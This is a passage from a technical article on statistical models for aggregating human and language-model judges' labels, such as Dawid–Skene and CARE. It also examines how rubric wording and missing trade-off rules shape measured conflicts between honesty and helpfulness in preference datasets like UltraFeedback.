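The sum is over the classes the item might belong to. Multiplying the judges' probabilities assumes that, for items of a given class, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Fitting the model means finding the prevalences and matrices that make this probability as high as possible. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", typically starts from the majority vote and repeats two steps. The first step takes the current prevalences and matrices as correct and calculates the probability $q_i(k)$ that item $i$ belongs to class $k$:

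$$q_i(k) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}$$

The second step takes these probabilities as correct and re-estimates the prevalences and matrices by counting each item fractionally:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(k), \qquad \theta_{j,k,l} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} q_i(k)}{\sum_i q_i(k)}$$

Suppose the probability that response A is the more honest one is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 in three pairs, and a judge chose A in the first and third. The judge's estimated chance of choosing A when A is more honest is (0.9 + 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3), or 60%. No round of the algorithm can make the data less probable under the model, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so the result can depend on the starting point.

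### Overruling a majority

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a small example with abstract categories that works equally well for honesty. Suppose the longer response is the more honest one in 20% of pairs, and three judges look at a new pair:

| Judge | Chooses the longer response when it is more honest | Chooses the longer response when it is less honest | Choice in this pair |
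|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Longer |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Longer |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Shorter |

Multiplying the prevalence of each case by the probabilities of the three judges' choices gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 if the longer response is more honest, and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 if the shorter one is. The longer response therefore has only an 11% chance of being the more honest one, although two of the three judges chose it.

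The low prevalence explains only part of this result. With equal prevalences the probability would be 34%, so the model would still overrule the majority. Judges 1 and 2 often choose the longer response when they shouldn't, so their votes are weak evidence, whereas judge 3 would probably have chosen the longer response if it were more honest.

When each judge is equally accurate on both classes, the model reduces to a weighted vote. A judge with accuracy $p$ gets a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.2 at 90% accuracy and 0.85 at 70%, so one judge with 90% accuracy outvotes two with 70%. A judge who is right half the time gets no weight.

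Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced labels for the meanings of 45 words, with up to 25 labels per sentence. It gave confident labels for most sentences, even for words that trained annotators had often labeled differently.

### Difficulty, guessing and rankings

GLAD, a later model from 2009, gives each judge an ability $a_j$ and each item an easiness $b_i$, and sets the probability of a correct label to $\sigma(a_j b_i)$. A judge with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, and 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. This helps with preference pairs because judges tend to make mistakes on the same close calls, and the original model has no term for item difficulty to account for that.

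MACE, from 2013, assumes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses according to a personal habit, such as always choosing the first response. It estimates how often each judge guesses and gives little weight to labels from judges who nearly always guess.

Crowd-BT, also from 2013, adds judge reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two responses, the chance that judge $j$ prefers the first is

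$$\eta_j\,\sigma(r_1 - r_2) + (1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

A judge with $\eta_j = 1$ follows the rewards, one with $\eta_j = 0.5$ chooses at random, and one with $\eta_j = 0$ reverses them. Each response has the same reward in every comparison, whereas the other models give each pair its own hidden label. When a prompt has four responses, four rewards must explain all six pairs, so a mistake in one comparison can be detected from the others.

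### Four classes for two criteria

All of these models can estimate honesty and helpfulness labels separately, but the question here is how the two relate. A natural extension assigns each pair of responses to one of four hidden classes: A is better on both criteria, B is better on both, A is more honest but B is more helpful, or the reverse. Nobody seems to have published such a model for honesty and helpfulness, so the version below is only an illustration with made-up error rates.

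Each judge labels both criteria, so a judge's label is also one of four combinations, and the confusion matrix is four by four. The estimated true conflict rate is the sum of the fitted prevalences of the two conflict classes. For each pair, the sum of the two classes' probabilities is the chance that the pair contains a real conflict.

Random error and the halo effect leave different patterns in the matrix. The table compares two judges. The first makes independent mistakes on 10% of pairs for each criterion. The second judges 70% of pairs the same way, but on the other 30% it goes by an overall impression and prefers the same response on both criteria. Within that 30%, it picks the better response 90% of the time when one response is better on both criteria, and picks either response equally often when the criteria conflict.

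| True class (helpful / honest) | Judge | Labels A / A | Labels A / B | Labels B / A | Labels B / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / A | Random error only | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| A / B | Random error only | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% |
| A / A | With halo effect | 83.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| A / B | With halo effect | 21.3% | 56.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

The first judge labels 18% of real agreements between the criteria as conflicts and 18% of real conflicts as agreements. The second mislabels 12.6% of agreements and 42.6% of conflicts. If the true conflict rate is 10%, the measured rate is 24% with the first judge and 17% with the second.

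With three judges of the same kind and a true conflict rate of 10%, the labels for a single pair would give these probabilities of a real conflict:

| Labels from the three judges | Random error only | With halo effect |
|---|---|---|
| One A / B, two A / A | 1% | 6% |
| Two A / B, one A / A | 50% | 69% |
| Three A / B | 98% | 98% |

A majority of judges reporting a conflict isn't always strong evidence of one, because real conflicts are rare and judges fairly often report conflicts that don't exist. The halo effect raises the probability of a real conflict in the first two rows because judges often report A / A even when the conflict is real, so an A / A report is only weak evidence against one. But this correction works only if the judges form their impressions independently. If a confident tone leads all three to prefer A on both criteria, the model will treat A / A as the true class.

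### What the data must contain

To fit the four-class model, researchers need labels that are compatible with only one set of prevalences and error rates. Statisticians call this identification. Counting unknowns gives a minimum requirement. Each judge's matrix has 12 free entries, because each of its four rows must add up to 1, and the prevalences add three more unknowns. The data supply the frequency of each possible combination of labels:

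| Judges per pair | Independent frequencies in the data | Unknowns in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 3 | 63 | 39 |

With one or two judges, different combinations of real conflict and judge error fit the labels equally well. UltraFeedback has only GPT-4's scores, so its 18% conflict rate was compatible with almost any error rate up to 10%. HelpSteer2 has several raters per response but no honesty criterion.

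Two judges can be enough if researchers have some correct labels from elsewhere. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fitted a Dawid–Skene model to labels from two language models that classified code comments. The study used 400 human labels to set the Dawid–Skene model's starting values and built in an assumption that the language models were usually right.

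Even with many judges, a latent-truth model needs some assumption about their accuracy. If every judge were wrong 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, the labels would look exactly as if every judge were right 80% of the time and the correct answers were reversed. The usual solution is to assume that most judges do better than chance.

There must also be enough pairs of each kind. If 10% of 400 pairs are conflicts, A is the more helpful response and B the more honest one in about 20 pairs, and researchers have to estimate a whole row of each judge's matrix from those 20. They could halve the unknowns per judge by assuming that judges treat A and B alike, since the two names are arbitrary. But a judge who favours whichever response comes first would violate that assumption unless the responses are shown in random order.

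Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a version of Dawid–Skene that treats each combination of language model and prompt wording as a separate judge. This makes it easy to get three judges, but one model may well repeat its mistakes under a new wording. Different people can also make the same mistake, particularly on difficult items. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators identifying names in text tended to miss the same hard ones.

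Judges look more reliable in a latent-truth model when they share more of their mistakes. Suppose a researcher runs GPT-4 three times at a setting where its answers never vary. The three sets of labels match perfectly, so the best-fitting model has no judge error, and its estimate of the true conflict rate is the rate in GPT-4's labels.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Two papers from 2026 try to model the dependence between judges instead of assuming that judges are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model that physicists apply to magnets. Each judge has a general tendency to vote yes or no, and each pair of judges has a coupling that makes them more or less likely to vote yes together. If the couplings are the same whatever the correct answer is, the best rule is a weighted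 vote whose weights account for redundant judges. If the couplings depend on the correct answer, the pattern of agreement between judges is also evidence about what that answer is.

They give an example of how badly the independence assumption can fail. Of three judges, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, but this time judge 1 votes no and judges 2 and 3 vote yes. A method that assumes independence gives yes a probability of 97%, even if it knows every judge's exact error rates. The correct probability is 4%, because this combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the answer is no.

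The example is rather artificial, because judges 1 and 3 vote yes more often when the true answer is no, and this set of votes would appear in only about one item in 400. But the paper also proves that the problem can persist with any number of judges, even if each is better than chance. Suppose the judges nearly always vote as a bloc when the true answer is yes, usually for yes but sometimes for no. A method that assumes independence treats a bloc vote for no as overwhelming evidence for no. The best rule treats any bloc vote as a sign that the answer is yes, because judges are more divided when the answer is no.

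In experiments with six language models as judges, allowing for dependence raised accuracy on all three tasks:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same couplings for both answers | Couplings depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

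The other approach assumes that judges make similar mistakes because they respond to the same irrelevant features. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as depending on the true quality of a response and on one or more hidden confounders, such as length or style. One version sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. It then uses how scores vary across all three groups to estimate how quality and the confounder affect each judge. The other version, for continuous scores, looks for the main patterns the judges' scores share.

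Neither version can identify which hidden factor is quality from the scores alone, so the researchers assume that quality causes the strongest variation shared by the judges. If most judges respond more strongly to a confident tone than to accuracy, the method would label tone as quality and treat accuracy as the confounder. The paper suggests checking against a small set of human ratings when this assumption is in doubt, but those ratings would need to come from people who aren't swayed by tone.

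The researchers tested CARE on 12 datasets, using between 11 and 20 language models as judges, all with at most 14 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback scores, it reduced the average error by 26.8% compared with majority voting and by 9% compared with simple averaging. Their results on PKU-SafeRLHF are closest to the question here, because the dataset has separate labels for which response is better and which is safer:

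| Method | Accuracy on "better" | Accuracy on "safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Average score | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| MACE | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| CARE, common patterns | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| CARE, three groups | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Dawid–Skene did 15 points worse than a majority vote on both criteria and only slightly better than guessing. Shared errors could explain this, since the model would give the most weight to the largest group of judges making the same mistakes. The version of CARE based on common patterns also did worse than a majority vote on both criteria, but the three-group version did best on "better" and nearly best on "safer". Without some correct labels, a developer wouldn't know which version to use.

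These models' confidence can be misleading for the same reason. Ba and colleagues found that the majority vote was wrong on 19.4% of their HaluEval test items, and still wrong on 12.2% of the half on which a Dawid–Skene model was most certain. When they selected half of the items with their own reliability score instead, the error rate was 7.9%. That score is partly based on comparing each judge's confidence in its verdict with a prediction from the other judges' responses. They warn that judges can agree because they share a bias, in which case measures of uncertainty may stay low when the verdict is wrong.

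### Scores on a continuous scale

Dawid–Skene treats a five-point scale as five unrelated categories and has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, needs only five numbers per judge by using the order of the ratings. Each response has a hidden quality $\theta$ that can take any value, and the chance that judge $i$ gives a rating of at least $k$ is

$$P(Y_i \geq k \mid \theta) = \sigma(\alpha_i\theta - \beta_{ik})$$

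The reliability $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the thresholds $\beta_{ik}$ set how good a response must be to earn each rating. A generous judge has low thresholds. The model therefore separates leniency from unreliability, so a judge who gives every response an extra point doesn't lose influence.

AGORA also comes closest to the two-criterion model, because it estimates how the hidden qualities on different dimensions are correlated. Ahn uses the correlation to improve the scores, because an incoherent summary is also likely to be less relevant. If the dimensions were honesty and helpfulness, researchers could use the same correlation to estimate how often the two conflict once random judge error is removed. Under the normal model used earlier, a hidden correlation of 0.9 between the two score gaps implies a conflict rate of 14%. But researchers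 would first have to remove differences between prompts, which inflate the correlation.

A halo effect, where a judge's overall impression raises both scores, would make the estimated conflict rate too low. AGORA assumes that a judge's errors on different dimensions are independent once the hidden qualities are fixed, so it can only fit this shared error as correlation between the qualities. A four-class confusion matrix avoids this problem for impressions that differ between judges, but it needs many more pairs.

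Ahn compared the method's scores with human ratings of summaries, dialogue and translations, using 100 random panels of five language models. With only 50 items to learn from, the rank correlations were:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.702 | 0.420 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

The improvements are consistent but small. Learning the correlation between dimensions added 0.004 to 0.011 on the summaries and dialogue. AGORA still beat the average rating in 96% of panels that included two models from the same family, which might share errors. Ahn acknowledges that any bias all the judges share carries over into the results.

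### Two camps with different standards

All these methods assume that each response has one true label or quality on each criterion. Suppose instead that ten judges hold two stable views of helpfulness, with six wanting detail and four wanting caution. The two standards favour different responses in 30% of pairs, and every judge applies their own standard correctly 95% of the time.

A two-class Dawid–Skene model fits these labels best when it treats the larger camp's standard as the hidden truth. It gives that camp's six judges an accuracy of 95%. The other four match that "truth" only when the two standards agree and the judges make no mistake, or when the standards differ and the judges make one. Their estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%, although they are just as careful as the other six.

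If the six then choose A and the four choose B, the model gives odds of about two million to one that A is more helpful. A reader who sees only the merged label can't tell that 40% of the judges disagreed.

The model can also get the conflict rate wrong. Suppose all the judges agree on which response is more honest, and the cautious camp always finds that response more helpful, so honesty and helpfulness never conflict by its standard. They conflict in 30% of pairs by the other camp's standard. The average rate across the ten judges is 18%, but the model estimates 30% with high confidence.

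The model can count the smaller camp's votes as evidence against the responses they chose. If the two standards favoured opposite responses in 70% of pairs, the model would put the smaller camp's accuracy at 32%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that a judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because the best rule reverses the first judge's votes. In Li's experiments, which used known correct answers, keeping weak judges and learning how to weight them gave better probability estimates than keeping only the five most accurate. Reversing votes makes sense when the judges are wrong, but if they hold a different standard, the same rule would treat their votes for B as evidence that A is more helpful.

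Real ratings show a similar loss of information. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) fitted Dawid–Skene to DICES, a dataset in which large groups of people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. In the version with more than 100 raters per conversation, the model assigned over 99% probability to one label for 98% of conversations. With ten sampled raters per conversation, its probabilities were much further from the full group's split than the shares of the ten votes were.

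Kohli notes that the algorithm recovers a single class, as its designers intended. The comparison also favours counting votes, because the target is the full group's vote count. It shows that the model discards disagreement, but not whether the disagreement was legitimate. If the minority had misread the conversations, discarding their votes would be right.

### Testing for one shared answer

Anthropologists who interviewed people about an unfamiliar culture had a similar problem because they knew neither the right answers nor which informants were knowledgeable. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed cultural consensus theory in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) to estimate both, much as Dawid and Skene had done for doctors. The theory includes a test of whether informants share one set of answers.

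The check uses how often each pair of judges agrees. Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of two-choice questions on which judges $i$ and $j$ give the same answer, and let $d_i$ be judge $i$'s competence, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect knowledge. If there is one answer key and the judges' errors are independent, then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = d_i\,d_j$$

The left side corrects the agreement rate for chance. If the equation holds, one competence value per judge explains the whole table of agreement between judges. Researchers test this by calculating the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of it each underlying pattern explains. When the judges share one answer key, the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. Two camps of judges make the second eigenvalue larger. By a common rule of thumb, the first should be at least three times the second if there is a single key.

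In the ten-judge example, the corrected agreement is 0.81 within a camp and 0.32 between camps, and the eigenvalue ratio is 2.6, so the test correctly rejects a single answer key. But if the two standards differed in 25% of pairs instead of 30%, the ratio would be 3.2 and the data would pass the test, even though four of the ten judges would still use a different standard from the other six.

Other results suggest that the threshold of 3 is only a rough guide. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios from 2.6 to 10.3 for datasets on subjects such as state capitals and art prices, and a single-key model worked well even on those below 3. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), a language model answered moral dilemmas as four different personas for each of 20 countries. The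 data for every country passed easily, with median ratios above 22, yet the personas disagreed on about a tenth of the dilemmas on average, and on up to a third in one country. A pass means that one answer key explains most of the agreement, so a dataset can pass and still contain a group of pairs on which people hold different standards.

The test requires judges to label many of the same pairs. According to *Culture as Consensus*, as few as four informants can give good results on familiar topics, but four judges are too few to reliably reveal a minority group with different views. In many preference datasets, few workers label any of the same pairs. That may be one reason the method is still rare in machine learning, as *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) observes.

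When the test fails, researchers can fit more than one answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model that does this for continuous ratings. The model also estimates how each person uses the scale, so someone who habitually gives high scores isn't mistaken for a member of a different camp. For the ten judges, two keys for helpfulness would recover both conflict rates, 30% for one camp and zero for the other.

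Even so, a second key doesn't show that the two camps merely want different things. The table of agreement would be the same whether the six judges who favour detail value it for good reasons or mistook the detailed response's confident tone for accuracy.

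## How much of the conflict comes from the rubric?

Latent-truth models estimate how reliably judges applied a criterion, not whether the criterion was good. Even perfect judges would report conflicts created by the rubric's wording and miss conflicts the wording hides. UltraFeedback's rubric probably causes both problems. Accuracy counts towards honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, so the three scores tend to rise and fall together, which can hide conflicts. But a correct answer can lose a point of honesty for hedging, which can produce a conflict when neither response is dishonest. Better wording could remove the conflicts over hedging, but not those where one response really is more useful and the other more candid. A trade-off rule can settle which response wins in those cases.

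### The wording of UltraFeedback's criteria

Cui and colleagues print only the instruction-following scale in full. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reused all four scales for a newer dataset, with some rewording, and print them in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. In outline, two of them run as follows:

| Score | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confident and entirely wrong | Significant inaccuracies or invented content |
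| 2 | Confident with major errors, or unconfident and entirely wrong | Some errors that may confuse the reader |
| 3 | "I don't know", confident with minor errors, or unconfident with significant mistakes | Accurate and useful enough for the task |
| 4 | Correct but unconfident, or slightly wrong with only vague signs of doubt | Accurate and extensive |
| 5 | Correct and confident, or precise about where it may be wrong | Accurate and in-depth |

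The truthfulness scale runs from complete hallucination (made-up or contradictory content) to no hallucination. All three scales therefore depend on whether the response is correct. A response with an error that may confuse the reader scores 2 or below on helpfulness, however much useful material it contains.

Under these scales, the conflict in the magnesium example mostly disappears. If response A's forecast of half as many migraines is wrong, A should score 1 or 2 on both criteria, and the cautious response B should score higher on both. If the forecast is right, A is correct and confident, so B can at best tie with it on honesty. To rate A more helpful but B more honest, a judge would have to consider the overstatement too slight to lower A's helpfulness score but serious enough to lower its honesty score. Otherwise, the judge is using the everyday meanings of "helpful" and "honest" instead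 of the scales.

The scales do allow other conflicts. Suppose two answers are correct, but one is short and unhedged, while the other is detailed and uses "probably" often. The short one gets 5 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness, and the detailed one gets 4 and 5. The more confident answer is then rated more honest, the reverse of what people usually imagine when they read that honesty and helpfulness conflict. GPT-4 wrote a rationale for every score in UltraFeedback, so researchers could count how many of the roughly 33,000 conflicts are of this type.

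The helpfulness instructions are also inconsistent about length. They list conciseness as a consideration, but the top two levels are for "extensive" and "in-depth" answers. A judge who follows the levels closely will tend to reward long answers, as GPT-4 did.

A correctness scale also requires a judge that knows the right answer. Cui and colleagues planned to assess honesty on two prompt collections, TruthfulQA and FLAN, because both come with reference answers. But about 40,000 of the 64,000 prompts came from three other collections, chosen for instruction-following and helpfulness. For most of those prompts, GPT-4 presumably had to rely on its own knowledge, and any gap in that knowledge could affect three scores at once.

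*ActiveUltraFeedback* also shows how easily people mix up these definitions. Like UltraFeedback, it adds a random principle to each model's instructions. Its appendix puts the principle about admitting uncertainty under "truthfulness" and the one about never making up facts under "honesty". Cui and colleagues have these the other way round, as does *principles*, a code file in which the data-annotation company Argilla lists UltraFeedback's prompts. The swap may be only a misprint, and it doesn't affect the judge's scales, which have the right headings. But it would mislead anyone who used the printed labels to study how an instruction to be honest changes a model's answers.

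The original honesty principle recommends phrases such as "I guess" and "perhaps", but the honesty scale treats similar phrases as signs of low confidence. A model that follows the principle and answers correctly may therefore get 4 for honesty, while a model that wasn't given the principle may get 5 for stating the same answer plainly.

### The score for "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual way of marking tests encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that is only 10% sure still gains on average by answering. To change this, a test can subtract a penalty $k$ for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to gain from answering only if

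$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If the developer wants answers only above a confidence of $t$, setting $k/(1+k) = t$ gives

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

UltraFeedback's honesty scale has a penalty built in. Compared with the 3 points for "I don't know", a confident answer gains two points if it is right and loses two if it is entirely wrong. That is equivalent to a penalty of 1, so the threshold is 50%. A hedged answer gets 4 if right and 2 if entirely wrong:

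| Chance of being right | Confident answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3 |

*Expected honesty score.*

Under this rubric, hedging the whole answer is never the best choice. The model scores higher by sounding sure when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and by declining to answer when the chance is below 50%. That's a poor design for a criterion meant to reward expressing uncertainty, although a response that identifies exactly which part is doubtful can still earn a 5.

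The helpfulness scale has no obvious place for "I don't know", but the judge still has to give it a score. The reply contains no errors, so levels 1 and 2 don't fit, but it contains no useful information, so level 3 doesn't fit either.

Suppose a model is 40% sure of its answer to each of a hundred questions, and each pair compares a confident guess with "I don't know". The judge knows the right answers and gives "I don't know" a 1 for helpfulness, the same as a wrong answer. The 40 correct guesses win on both criteria, and the 60 wrong ones lose on honesty and tie on helpfulness, so no pair contains a conflict. Yet the honesty labels favour declining by 60 to 40, while the helpfulness labels, with ties dropped, favour guessing by 40 to 0. A model trained on the honesty labels would learn to decline these questions, and one trained on the helpfulness labels would learn to guess. If the judge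 had given "I don't know" a 2, that answer would also have beaten the wrong guesses on helpfulness, and both sets of labels would have favoured declining.

So a rubric can make two objectives compete without producing any conflicts in the data, and whether conflicts appear can depend on one unspecified score.

Preference labels also omit the size of the penalty. A label records only which response won, so a win over a dangerously wrong answer looks the same as a win over a harmlessly wrong one. If the judge knows the answers, the threshold for guessing is therefore 50% whatever penalty the developer intended, unless training also uses the size of the score gap. A developer who wants a threshold of 75% could count each win for "I don't know" three times, which is the same $t/(1-t)$ with $t = 0.75$.

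### When the rubric has no trade-off rule

Even with perfect definitions, a rubric that scores honesty and helpfulness separately doesn't determine which response is better overall. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a precise test of when it does. Let $x_k$ be A's score minus B's on criterion $k$, and let $W$ be the set of weightings that the rubric permits. A verdict for A has what they call specification support only if A leads under every permitted weighting:

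$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

The rubric supports a verdict for B only if B scores higher than A under every weighting the rubric permits. If some permitted weightings favour A and others favour B, any verdict depends on something that isn't in the rubric.

Suppose A leads B by 2 points on helpfulness and trails it by 3 on honesty, as in the earlier example. If helpfulness has weight $w$, A's overall lead is $2w - 3(1-w) = 5w - 3$, which is positive when $w$ is above 0.6.

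| Weights permitted for helpfulness | A's overall lead | Supported winner |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | −3 to 2 | None |
| 50% to 80% | −0.5 to 1 | None |
| 70% to 90% | 0.5 to 1.5 | A |
| 20% to 50% | −2 to −0.5 | B |

The rubric can determine a winner without giving exact weights, as long as the same response wins under every weighting it allows. If it allows any weighting that gives each criterion some weight, it determines a winner only when one response is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

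UltraFeedback's overall scores come from a prompt without such a rule. Besides the four separate scores, GPT-4 gave each response an overall mark from 1 to 10. The prompt told GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following but gave no weights, so GPT-4 had to supply its own. Many developers use a version of the dataset with only one label per prompt. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that this version uses the response with the highest GPT-4 score as the preferred one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one.

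Some of the overall scores were also wrong. When Argilla sorted the preferred responses by overall score, it found some with a 10 and a highly negative written critique from GPT-4. The company reported the error and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. It also rebuilt the labels from the average of the four criterion scores, which changed the preferred response for about half of the prompts.

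The error can't explain most of that change. Even if each of the 2,000 examples belonged to a different prompt, they would cover only about 3% of the dataset. Some of the rest must come from ties, because averages of four scores on a five-point scale are often equal, and some may come from random variation in GPT-4's scoring. But much of it probably comes from replacing GPT-4's unstated weights with equal ones. The faulty marks don't affect the 18% conflict rate between honesty and helpfulness, which comes from the separate scores.

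Equal weights still favor correctness because three of the four scales include it. A single factual error can lower a response's score on all three.

Argilla also trained a model on the new labels, otherwise following the recipe for an existing model, Zephyr. The two models scored almost the same on two general chat tests, with 7.30 and 7.34 out of 10 on one and win rates of 91.4% and 90.6% on the other. If half of the preferred responses can change with so little effect, a good result on such tests is weak evidence that the labels reflect the trade-off a developer wanted.

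*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) looks for the trade-off in the single labels themselves. It concerns safety, not honesty, but the method would work for either. The study rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three automatic scorers and counted how often each gave the higher score to the response labelled as preferred in the dataset. Two general-purpose reward models did so in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained to recognise safe responses did so in only 45.2%, slightly but significantly less than the 50% expected by chance. The study interprets these results to mean that the labels contain a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety.

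The result fits that interpretation but is weaker than it sounds. A rate of 45.2% means the labels are nearly unrelated to this scorer's safety scores, not that they usually favour the less safe response. Most of the prompts probably raise no safety question, and on those the scores may reflect something irrelevant, such as length.

### How judges fill the gap

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to find out what language-model judges do when a rubric doesn't determine a winner. The tasks are simple, such as comparing two numbers or converting units, so that software can check every response against five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. The criteria conflict in 1,345 of the 4,200 pairs, meaning that each response meets at least one criterion the other fails. In the rest, one response dominates or the two score the same.

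In the main experiment, the judges received a list of which response was better on each criterion, so they didn't have to assess the responses themselves. They were told to pick a winner only in cases of dominance and to declare every conflict undecided. The rule explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open-weight models, working without step-by-step reasoning, handled every case of dominance and equality correctly. But they also picked winners in conflicts, at rates ranging from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

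The researchers then swapped the two responses to see which of these choices were stable. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response in both orders, and that response always won on more criteria. In these cases, the models had in effect used the majority vote that the instructions banned. Many of their other choices depended on the order. In 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the same position both times, so most of its verdicts reflected no trade-off.

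Models that reason before answering rarely make this mistake. In a similar test, three of them together broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements. The strongest judge, GPT-6.1-sol, also followed the rule when it had to score the responses itself, declaring no winner in any of 400 presentations of a conflict (200 pairs, each in both orders).

When the researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol the same 400 pairs without saying how to trade off the criteria, it picked a winner in 176 (44.0%). Its own criterion scores conflicted every time, but in 119 of those cases it stated no assumption about which criterion mattered more. The prompts also required different formats, so the missing trade-off rule may not account for the whole difference.

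Picking a winner can be reasonable even when the rubric gives no weights, because the person asking may well want the judge to decide what matters. But someone who later trains on the label can't tell that the judge chose between a more concise response and a more complete one by assuming which quality mattered more, or that another judge following the same rubric could have chosen the other response.

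A stated rule can leave some room for judgement. Pan and colleagues tried such a rule on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared two models on four criteria (task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction, and trust and safety) and named an overall winner. In 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, one model dominated. Limiting each criterion's weight to between 20% and 40% decided another 756 comparisons, in all of which three criteria favoured one model and the fourth favoured the other.

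That rule contradicted the person's own overall choice in 3.9% of the newly decided comparisons, compared with 0.9% of those where one model dominated. So three criteria nearly always outweighed one, although a halo effect might also produce this pattern if people picked a winner first and scored the criteria to match. The researchers also tried a rule that allowed trust and safety to have up to 55% of the weight. It left 238 of the 756 comparisons undecided, all cases where the model that won on the other three criteria lost on trust and safety. A developer who cares especially about honesty could write a similar rule that sends a response to a person for review if it loses only on honesty, instead of letting it win automatically.

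It's harder to infer a rule from people's choices. For each of 80 raters in another dataset, MultiPref, the researchers used up to four past conflicts to infer which weightings would explain the rater's overall preferences. No weighting could explain the preferences of two raters. For the other 78, the inferred weightings decided 110 more comparisons. The raters had a preference in 106 of these, and the weightings contradicted it in 16. A rule's results also depend on whose scores it uses. When the researchers replaced a rater's criterion scores with other people's, the dominance rule contradicted that rater's overall choice far more often.

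### Does clearer wording help?

If judges disagree because a clause is ambiguous, rewriting the clause should help. Han and Kim (2026) automated this rewriting in *Agreement Without Alignment*. A language model split each rubric into small clauses, and five judges from three companies applied them to a sample of items. The model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

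| Dataset | Change in agreement among the judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval: news summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR: dialogue | +0.027 | +0.005 |

*Agreement among judges is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The measure of agreement with people varies by dataset.*

Only the increase in agreement among judges on SummEval met the standards that Han and Kim had set in advance. It came from rewriting the targeted clauses, since the control edits barely changed agreement. But the judges got no closer to the experts who had rated the same summaries. On all three datasets, the judges were slightly closer to people after the control edits than after the targeted ones, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

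Han and Kim argue that disagreement among judges shows where a clause is ambiguous but not which reading the human annotators had in mind. Suppose half of the judges take "honest" to mean accurate and the other half take it to mean cautious. An editor could make them unanimous by writing either meaning into the rubric. If the annotators meant "accurate" but the editor chose "cautious", hedged answers would win on honesty more consistently, and the resulting conflicts with helpfulness would look more reliable. A few human labels would be enough to catch the mistake.

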